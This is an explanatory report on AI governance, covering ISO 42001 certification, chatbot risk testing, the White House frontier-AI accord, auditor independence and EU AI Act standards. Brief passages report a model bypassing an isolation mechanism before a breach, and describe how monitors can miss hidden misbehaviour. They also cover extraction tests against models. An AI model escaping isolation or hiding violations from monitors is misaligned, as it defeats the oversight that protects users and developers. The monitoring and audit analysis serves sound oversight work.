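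ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guide from Canada's industry department, lists risk management, accountability and monitoring among the subjects the standard covers. A firm can hire an outside body to audit it against the requirements and issue a certificate. Anthropic, for example, was certified by the audit firm Schellman.

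The certificate applies to the organisation, not to its products. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) compares it to ISO 9001, the quality standard, which does not specify what any of a factory's products must do. A certified bank has a procedure for assessing its chatbot's risks, but it could follow that procedure, run a weak test and release a chatbot that leaks data.

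Even the procedure may not reach the people who do the work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a start-up that held the certificate and found that AI governance had existed mainly in one officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One task that came out of their study was to tell the developers about the company's ISO 42001 risk management.

Certification is still useful because a product test goes out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model, and a working process should trigger a new test. A buyer therefore needs to see both the certificate and recent test results. ISED advises small firms to choose vendors whose products conform to AI standards, but a vendor's ISO 42001 certificate doesn't show that any of its products conform.

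### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The bank turns the principle that customer data should be secure into two requirements: the chatbot may read only the records of the customer who has logged in, and the supplier may not keep those records or train on them. It might then assign the work as follows.

| Question | The bank's decision | NIST function | Evidence |
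|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the risk? | The head of retail banking, with a budget for testing | Govern | Written appointment, budget, signed launch decision |
| What can the chatbot reach? | Balances and transactions, which it can read but not change | Map | Diagram of data flows, supplier's contract |
| What does the bank test? | Testers from outside the project try 2,000 times to get another customer's data, and any success blocks the launch | Measure | Prompts, results, repairs |
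| What does it log? | Each request for records, with the time, customer, account and model version | Measure | Log entries that match the database's own records |
| Who may switch it off? | The security manager on duty, at any hour, without asking the owner | Manage | Reports of practice shutdowns |

The head of retail banking is a sensible owner because they can delay the launch, but they also have a reason not to, since a working chatbot saves money. The bank therefore gives the off switch to the security manager. It also needs enough phone staff to serve customers while the chatbot is down, or the security manager will hesitate to use the switch.

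Even if all 2,000 attempts fail, the chatbot may not be secure. If the attempts were a random sample of what real attackers would try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A better control is to have the database itself check the customer's login and release only that customer's records, even if the customer has tricked the chatbot.

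The logs also create a risk, because they show who banks where and when. The bank can limit this risk by recording which account the chatbot read but not the balance, and by deleting entries after a set period. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the testers can repeat their tests.

An ISO 42001 auditor would look for much of the same evidence, including the owner's appointment, the risk assessment and signs that the bank acts on problems. But neither the standard nor NIST's framework specifies how many attempts a test must include. A bank whose procedure called for 20 attempts could also earn the certificate, so customers and regulators have to ask for the test itself to find out how secure the chatbot is.

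### Two playbooks for companies

The World Economic Forum wrote its playbook with Accenture, a consulting firm. Its nine "plays" include appointing leaders for AI governance and being open about incidents, and each has separate actions for companies and governments. ISED's toolkit is for firms with fewer than 250 employees that use AI systems in their business. It builds on the G7's Hiroshima principles and a July 2025 workshop. The workshop and a follow-up survey together had more than 260 participants from 26 countries.

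Some of their instructions are much easier to audit than others.

| Instruction | Playbook | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| List every use of AI, with its purpose, data sources and owner | World Economic Forum | Yes, by comparing the list with purchases and the software in use |
| Separate the teams that deliver AI from those that check it | World Economic Forum | Yes, from reporting lines and sign-offs |
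| Set thresholds at which an incident triggers a review or an outside report | World Economic Forum | Yes, once the company has chosen them |
| Promote a culture of mutual trust | World Economic Forum | Hardly, though a staff survey might help |
| Think carefully about the risks before using an AI system | ISED | Only if the firm writes its reasoning down |
| Monitor a customer service chatbot's answers and act on problems | ISED | Partly, since the firm decides how many answers to read |

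The World Economic Forum's playbook gives an auditor more to check, but it assumes a company with plenty of staff. A firm of 12 people may not be able to have one person set up the chatbot and another check it. ISED's toolkit is mostly a directory of other resources, some of which may help a small firm more than a procedure it lacks the staff to run. One is the Canadian government's public list of AI suppliers it has vetted, although it compiled the list for its own purchases. Another is a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees, which sets requirements. Neither document sets deadlines, and both leave most decisions about evidence to the firm.

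The World Economic Forum also reports a 2025 survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford, which placed 81% in the first two of four stages of responsible AI and less than 1% in the last. The share in the third stage rose from 14% to 19% in a year, but the share in the first, where efforts are ad hoc, also rose, from 8% to 14%. The previous survey covered only 1,000 companies, so both changes may partly reflect who took part. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI and has an interest in finding that companies need it.

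### A start-up tries to apply the rules

Surveys like this measure how far companies have got, but show little of what happens when a team tries to apply a list of requirements. Jarvers watched this from inside the start-up as its AI governance officer. The company makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers, and employs about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were.

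Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes, the most time management thought it could spare. They compared the requirements with their current work, proposed ways to meet them, and ranked the proposals by impact and effort. An outside researcher helped run the workshop. The participants filled in surveys before and after it, and the researchers tracked what the company did over the next eight weeks.

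The developers were most willing to do work that also solved a problem of their own. They already wanted better logs because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. They installed one tool both to help with debugging and to comply with the Act. Some requirements needed almost no work. When the company checked whether users could tell they were dealing with AI, it found that the product's existing labels and messages made this clear.

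The developers were much less positive about formal risk management and technical documentation. They rated both as high in effort and low in impact, and called the benefits of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They felt that they already dealt with risks when they tested and reviewed code, and that formal risk management mainly served auditors.

This makes AI hard to audit, because auditors depend on the records that developers least want to write. The logging tool suggests a partial solution: take evidence from systems that developers use anyway. The bank's engineers, for example, could use the log of account requests to trace wrong answers, which would give them a reason to keep it accurate.

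After the workshop, some participants wrote that they now saw regulation as a possible source of improvements, but seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. These are the views of eight people at a willing company, and a colleague with a stake in the result had designed the workshop. Some of the enthusiasm may have been politeness, and the complaints are more convincing because politeness would have discouraged them.

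### Why the work stalls

A governance officer with no budget or veto has to rely on persuasion. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite research by Ali and colleagues, who found that ethics staff lacked formal authority and took personal risks when they pressed for changes. The World Economic Forum lists pressure for quick returns and too little spending on specialist staff and tools among the obstacles inside companies. The project behind the unfinished forced-labour prototype in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study also had no money or mandate to involve the people the prototype would affect.

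NIST's *Manage*, another chapter of the Playbook, suggests documenting whether the organisation has a way to evaluate if its risk teams are "empowered and resourced". An auditor could make this concrete by asking for a team's budget and the last launch it delayed. If the team has never delayed a launch, it may have had no power to stop one, or every project it reviewed may have been good.

Other teams have the authority but join too late. If security staff first see the chatbot after the bank has signed the contract, they may find that the supplier doesn't have to hand over logs or announce changes to the model. They can still test the chatbot, but they have much less power to get the terms changed. The trust marks in the OECD's catalogue could reinforce the habit of involving these teams late, because most apply late in development. Papademas and colleagues argue that flaws in the data or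 design may by then be too expensive to fix, and recommend ethical risk assessments at the design stage.

The OECD's catalogue has few tools for digital security and is aimed largely at specialists. Papademas and colleagues found that its trust marks were mostly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and that programming was among the skills most often required. A compliance officer at the bank would get little help from these trust marks. However, the researchers used the OECD's labels without rechecking them, and they counted tools without testing any. The bank could also find security tools outside the catalogue, since much of the work of protecting a chatbot's database is ordinary cybersecurity.

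The start-up had a similar problem with the law. It used other companies' models, so its staff struggled to see what the Act's data governance rules required of them. One participant said that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". The Act also provided for a simplified technical documentation form for small firms, but 18 months after the law was enacted the form had not appeared, and the company did not know whether to write the full version or wait.

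A company that solves all of these problems is still checking its own work. Papademas and colleagues found that companies use trust marks largely to police themselves. They recommend independent audits and linking the marks to regulations or contracts.

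## Having an independent party audit the result

People who build a control tend to believe that it works, and their colleagues often have reasons not to ask awkward questions about it. An outside auditor is freer to ask, but only with stated criteria, access to the evidence, enough skill to understand it, and independence from the client. Somebody outside the client also has to see the finding and be able to act on it.

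A favourable report may mean very little if the assessor isn't independent or the scope leaves out major risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an assessor who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and reports good results. If the assessor's firm also helped design the controls, it is assessing its own work. If the biggest risks fell outside the scope, customers may still read the report as approval of the whole system. Desai therefore wants reports to state who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

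### Auditing a company, a model or an application

An auditor can examine the organisation that develops a model, the model itself, or an application built on it. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, takes these levels from work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, and asks what an outsider can verify at each. The answers for a pharmacy's chatbot running on a rented model are roughly as follows.

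| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's organisation | Policies, test procedures, records of decisions | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whether the model is safe |
| The model | Its answers to test questions and to attempts at manipulation | How often it fails under the tested conditions | How much harm the failures would do in a pharmacy |
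| The application | The chatbot in use, with its software, customers and logs | Whether it gives these customers harmful answers | How the model behaves elsewhere |

An audit for an ISO 42001 certificate examines the organisation.

Pinacho-Davidson thinks outside auditors should put most of their effort into applications, because few laws let them look deeply into a developer's organisation and a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. For a pharmacy's chatbot, the auditor would begin with software that sends the model hostile questions without any knowledge of how the model works, then add what the pharmacy knows about its customers, its own rules and the likely dangers. The same fault can matter much more in one application than another, since invented numbers are a nuisance in a chatbot that recommends films but could kill someone in one that answers questions about doses.

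This is good advice for the pharmacy, which can't inspect its supplier anyway. It works less well for frontier models, because some of their worst dangers arise at the developer, before any customer has built anything. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An audit of a pharmacy's chatbot would not have found that weakness.

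Testing the model might not have been enough either. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the breach. To learn this, an auditor would have needed to read the company's emails or interview its staff.

### From a named risk to a grade

At any level, the auditor has to turn a concern into something measurable. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, note that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist and that almost all of them only name the risks. Their firm, Eticas, has built its own from more than ten years of evaluations and audits. They illustrate it by following one risk, the leaking of personal data, through to a grade.

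Galdon Clavell and colleagues start with the ways a leak can happen. A model might repeat personal data memorised in training, or reveal data that somebody entered while using it. To test for leaks of entered data, the auditor gives the model an email address, tries to extract it and calculates how often this succeeds. The auditor then makes the test harder by first showing the model examples in which it discloses an address. They illustrate this with published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

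| Examples shown to the model | Attempts that revealed the address | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

Grades run from A to E and follow the worst severity, so the model gets an E. The average disclosure rate of 45% would have hidden that the model disclosed nothing in the plain attempts but disclosed data about half the time after a single example, which is the most useful result. Eticas is stricter about memorised data, where severity 5 starts at a rate of 30% instead of 60%. People who type in their own address have some idea that they have exposed it, but people whose data the model memorised may not know that it is exposed.

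Another auditor could judge the same figures more leniently. Under Pinacho-Davidson's approach, a fault is most serious when it appears in ordinary conversation and less serious when somebody has to manipulate the model to produce it. GPT-4-0314 revealed nothing without manipulation, so an auditor using this approach would rate it considerably better. The approach suits a pharmacy that is mainly worried about accidents. Eticas's approach is safer for a bank, or for a developer worried about biological weapons, because their main threat is deliberate manipulation.

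The client and the auditor therefore need to agree on the criteria before testing, including how demanding the tests will be. If the grade depends on the worst result, the auditor also has an incentive to skip the harder tests. If the audit had covered only the first row of the table, GPT-4-0314 would have had a severity of 1.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that the example has limits. The results came from a public benchmark, not a client's system, and the severity thresholds are a first attempt. Eticas also keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can check the E grade but can't recalculate grades for most other risks. The method still has no test for leaks from one customer to another, which a bank would most want to rule out.

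### The White House accord

The largest current attempt to bring outside auditors into frontier AI companies is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

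Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
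2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

The arrangement resembles how large companies oversee their accounts, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. Its main strength is that the external auditor can still report a problem to the board if managers ignore the internal team.

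The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them and calls Musk's company SpaceX. The last column gives evidence an outsider might ask for.

| Deadline | Commitment | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's members, budget and powers |
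| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, with a date |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | The date of the meeting and a summary of its decisions |

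A company could meet every one of these deadlines before its auditor had checked anything because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board review is only an aim, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have kept its commitment.

The accord also gives the auditor weak criteria. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that designs a filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests passes if it stops 60%. Another that aims for 99% and reaches 97% fails, although its filter is much better. The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal, so each company may set its own. They are also due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, who may have to agree on a scope before knowing the standards.

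The wording "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose which of the two to hire. An evaluator might test a model for dangerous abilities without checking whether the company follows its own rules. METR, for example, did not set out to verify this when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. Both kinds of work are valuable, but a company that hires only an evaluator may learn very little about its own organisation.

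The accord names the board committee as the recipient of the auditor's reports but names no one outside the company, so the public might never find out if a company ignored its auditor. The companies promise to fix what the auditors find, but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

### Whether a voluntary promise is enough

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato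 Institute, Londono (2026) considers this path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves while racing one another. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race would reduce the risks (quoted by Duball). Many Americans probably share his distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

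Pascal is right that the accord does little to change the companies' incentives, but it gives outsiders something to ask about. From January, a journalist or an investor can ask each of the six companies which auditor it hired and what the auditor is allowed to examine, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

Zuckerberg's defence depends on a next step. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that write the standards for their own audits will be tempted to choose ones they already meet, though they also know best which controls are feasible. Duball reports that Trump still opposes a federal law.

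The courts may impose consequences sooner. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. In a case like that, an auditor's report could help the company by showing that it had been careful, or help the plaintiffs by showing that it had known about a weakness and done nothing. This gives companies a good reason to fix problems quickly, but also a reason to keep the auditor's scope narrow. Many employers in New York City seem to have reacted to a similar risk by keeping their hiring audits private.

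### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028. No other state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The accord should bring in auditors a year or more before the Illinois law does, but the law requires repeat audits. A developer that dislikes its auditor's first report could let the contract lapse in 2027 and break only a voluntary promise. From 2028, a developer covered by the law would still need an audit each year. The accord could also help companies prepare for that requirement. Those that complete an audit in 2027 will find out which records they failed to keep while they still have time to start keeping them.

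An annual audit suits an organisation better than a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks apart, so an auditor who tests one model each year will miss most releases. An auditor could sensibly review the company's process once a year, including whether it tests each model properly, while outside evaluators test the most capable models before release.

### Who accredits the auditors

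In established fields of certification, an accreditation body checks that the firms issuing certificates are competent and impartial. Frontier AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, independent review of the auditor's work, and accreditation where appropriate.

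*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules on auditors. It adds that a credible market protects auditors who work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Both writers stand to gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and certified the management system of Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories. Strict rules would keep out some of its cheaper competitors.

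Even so, their argument is sound. A company that only needs to say it has an auditor has every reason to pick a cheap and lenient one, and an outsider reading two favourable reports can't easily tell which auditor tried harder. But accreditation could favour large firms that are good at checking paperwork, and small groups that know how to break a model might find it too expensive.

An AI audit requires both technical and assurance skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. A new service tries to combine these skills by pairing SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that testers repeat every quarter. It is a joint effort of the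 AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that wrote an audit standard for AI.

AIUC developed its standard with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 firms, according to Deutscher, so it should suit businesses that buy AI agents. But the same auditors may not be able to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist. They would need biologists for that, probably including some with government security clearance.

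### Who pays them

The six companies will hire their own auditors, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed may soften its conclusions. Financial auditing has the same problem and has only partly solved it. After the Enron scandal, the United States put audit committees of independent directors in charge of hiring listed companies' auditors, and banned those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

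The accord provides for a suitable committee, but companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, and the committee's compliance review isn't due until the end of January. Unless the committee is already at work, managers may choose the auditor who checks their own controls. A company could easily avoid this by having independent directors approve the contract and by giving the auditor a term of several years that managers can't cut short.

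Companies could also pay for audits through a separate body. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter to AI developers from an organization funded this way. Meta created the Board to review its decisions about posts on its platforms, and paid for it through a separate trust. A trust makes it harder for a company to cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling, although the company still decides how much to put in. Frontier developers could jointly pay into a similar fund, which would assign an auditor to each of them.

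A government could choose the auditors instead, perhaps through the ten-person board that Trump has said he is considering to police AI safety. But officials can have conflicts of interest too. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave US$25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A public body would need independence rules, as a private auditor does.

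### How much they get to see

Evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already test these models, although Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into them because they are so complex. Questioning a model shows only how it behaves in the test. To assess the accord's first layer of controls, an auditor would also need logs of how the company uses its models internally, records of past incidents, and interviews with the people who decide on releases.

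Developers have a legitimate worry that an auditor with a copy of the weights, or a list of requests that defeat the safeguards, becomes another target for thieves. For most of the work, the auditor can use the company's machines on its premises and leave with notes instead of data.

An internal audit team avoids some of these problems because it already works under the company's security rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares teams made up of employees, outsiders or both, and examines how often they should audit and how much sensitive information they need. Under the accord, the internal team could gather the evidence and the external auditor could check a sample of it, which would save time. The external auditor would have to choose the sample, because otherwise the company could hand over only its best records.

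Access also lets an auditor test a control instead of reading about it. Anthropic reported that certain kinds of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure that depends on how much its monitoring misses. Suppose a company's monitor flags 80 in every million completions, or 0.008%, which is below that limit. The auditor secretly plants 100 known violations in the logs, and the monitor catches 40. If real violations are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and the monitor raises no false alarms, the true number is 80 divided by 0.4, or about 200 in a million, which is 0.02%.

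Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, particularly if the model is good at hiding them, so even the estimate of 200 could be too low. The auditor should therefore report the 40% detection rate along with the estimate. The company could then improve its monitor, and the next auditor could plant another 100 violations to see whether the detection rate had risen.

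## Putting the practices into law and technical standards

The White House accord lets each company define the controls that its auditor will check. A law can remove that choice only if someone writes criteria precise enough to check against, and few legislators could write a test for a hiring tool or a language model. The European Union leaves the details to standards bodies and, for general-purpose models, to a code of practice. California and New York let developers write most of the details themselves and require them to follow what they write.

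### Following one requirement through the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes AI built into regulated products, as well as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Suppose a company sells European employers the hiring tool from the earlier example, which selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Article 10 of the Act requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. The article leaves open which measure of bias to use and how large a difference is acceptable. The detail is supposed to come from a technical standard, in these steps:

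1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks standards bodies to write the detail. Its request on AI went to CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers ten areas, including the quality of datasets, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of experts, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or write the text.
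3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. A company that follows the standard then enjoys a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

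If the seller of the hiring tool follows the standard, the presumption means that a regulator has to prove the company broke the law anyway. Without the presumption, the seller would have to convince the regulator that its own way of handling bias was good enough. Following the standards is voluntary, but the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission from September 2025, points out that it can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. The wording of a standard matters even more because the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own conformity without an outside auditor.

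### Where the bias standard stands

The bias requirement has reached the draft stage as prEN 18283. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed it as under development, along with the drafts on datasets and cybersecurity.

In 2025 Davenport, convenor of one of the committee's working groups, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline covered how to assess bias in datasets, reduce it in raw data and in the labels people add, and limit its effects. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias". An auditor would need that part most, because the hiring tool does well on some measures and badly on others.

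The draft's scope is also a little worrying. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A company that never specified equal selection rates might therefore conclude that unequal rates are not a bias it has to correct. EU discrimination law would still apply to the employer, but the standard would have done little to prevent the problem.

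The European Commission may catch weaknesses like this when it reviews the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it described a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A standard that listed five measures of fairness and let the company pick one would be unlikely to pass. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

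A good measure also needs data on applicants' race and sex, which New York's auditors often lacked. In Europe, data protection law restricts companies' use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which should make measurement easier once there is agreement on what to measure.

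Only one of the standards, EN 18286, had completed the whole route by late October 2026. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures the provider uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft the standard, welcomed it for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)).

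Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 mainly concerns the organisation and its procedures. The Commission considered using the ISO standard for this purpose but rejected it because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act and its management system has a different aim. ISO's management standards largely address risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. An ISO 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act. The seller of the hiring tool can now obtain that presumption for its quality management, but still has nothing comparable for bias.

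### How far late standards delayed the law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October they adopted measures they called exceptional (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if it passed the earlier one.

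This was too late for the original timetable, under which the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
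| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

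Late standards were one of several reasons for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, also mentions the difficulty of setting up national authorities. But the Commission's original proposal tied the start date directly to the standards. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes it, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, or an official substitute, were available. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible ones. This suggests that the missing standards were the main practical obstacle, although politicians were clearly concerned about competitiveness too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the talk of simplification and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time and left the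 Act's excessive demands in place.

The final law kept the latest dates and dropped the link to the standards. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the committee has more time, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out. But the bias standard could slip again, and the seller of the hiring tool would still have to comply in December 2027, with at best some guidance from the Commission on what "appropriate" means.

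### Who decides what is acceptable

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that large technology companies dominated JTC 21, and that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out who its experts worked for. Anjinho opened an inquiry and observed that the committee would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that these standards form part of EU law, so private organisations were in effect writing some of that law.

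Others share this concern. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, describes technical standard-setting as "primarily for business and by business" and argues that other groups must be able to take part when a standard affects them. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. But a bias standard for hiring tools would almost certainly affect those rights.

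The Commission replied that companies' role is "central" because turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise and companies are the standards' main users. Since 1985, it has followed an approach in which legislators set the essential requirements and standards bodies supply the technical detail. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of those involved.

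That figure is hard to interpret because the Commission does not know the experts' affiliations, and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. Counting experts is also a poor way to measure influence in a process that takes years of unpaid meetings. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields, not just AI. Still, companies don't control everything. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups.

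Legislators can't write the test procedures, because tests go out of date too quickly. But much of the dispute is about whose harm matters more, which elected politicians could decide. They could choose whether to judge the hiring tool by its impact ratio or by its true positive rate, and how large a gap to allow. They could leave statistical questions, such as how to calculate an impact ratio when some applicants' race is unknown, to the committee. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if a standard is inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

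On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was reviewing the substance of their work. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency. The public can comment on drafts but still has no general right to see the minutes showing how the committee reached them. The Commission's October proposals would speed up the standards system and give smaller companies a larger role in it (EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)). Smaller companies might balance the large ones, but they would not necessarily represent rejected job applicants.

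### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Providers of these models can instead use a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is only for providers of the most capable models, which the Act considers to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

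The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The "more than 180 organizations" mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, which covers matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

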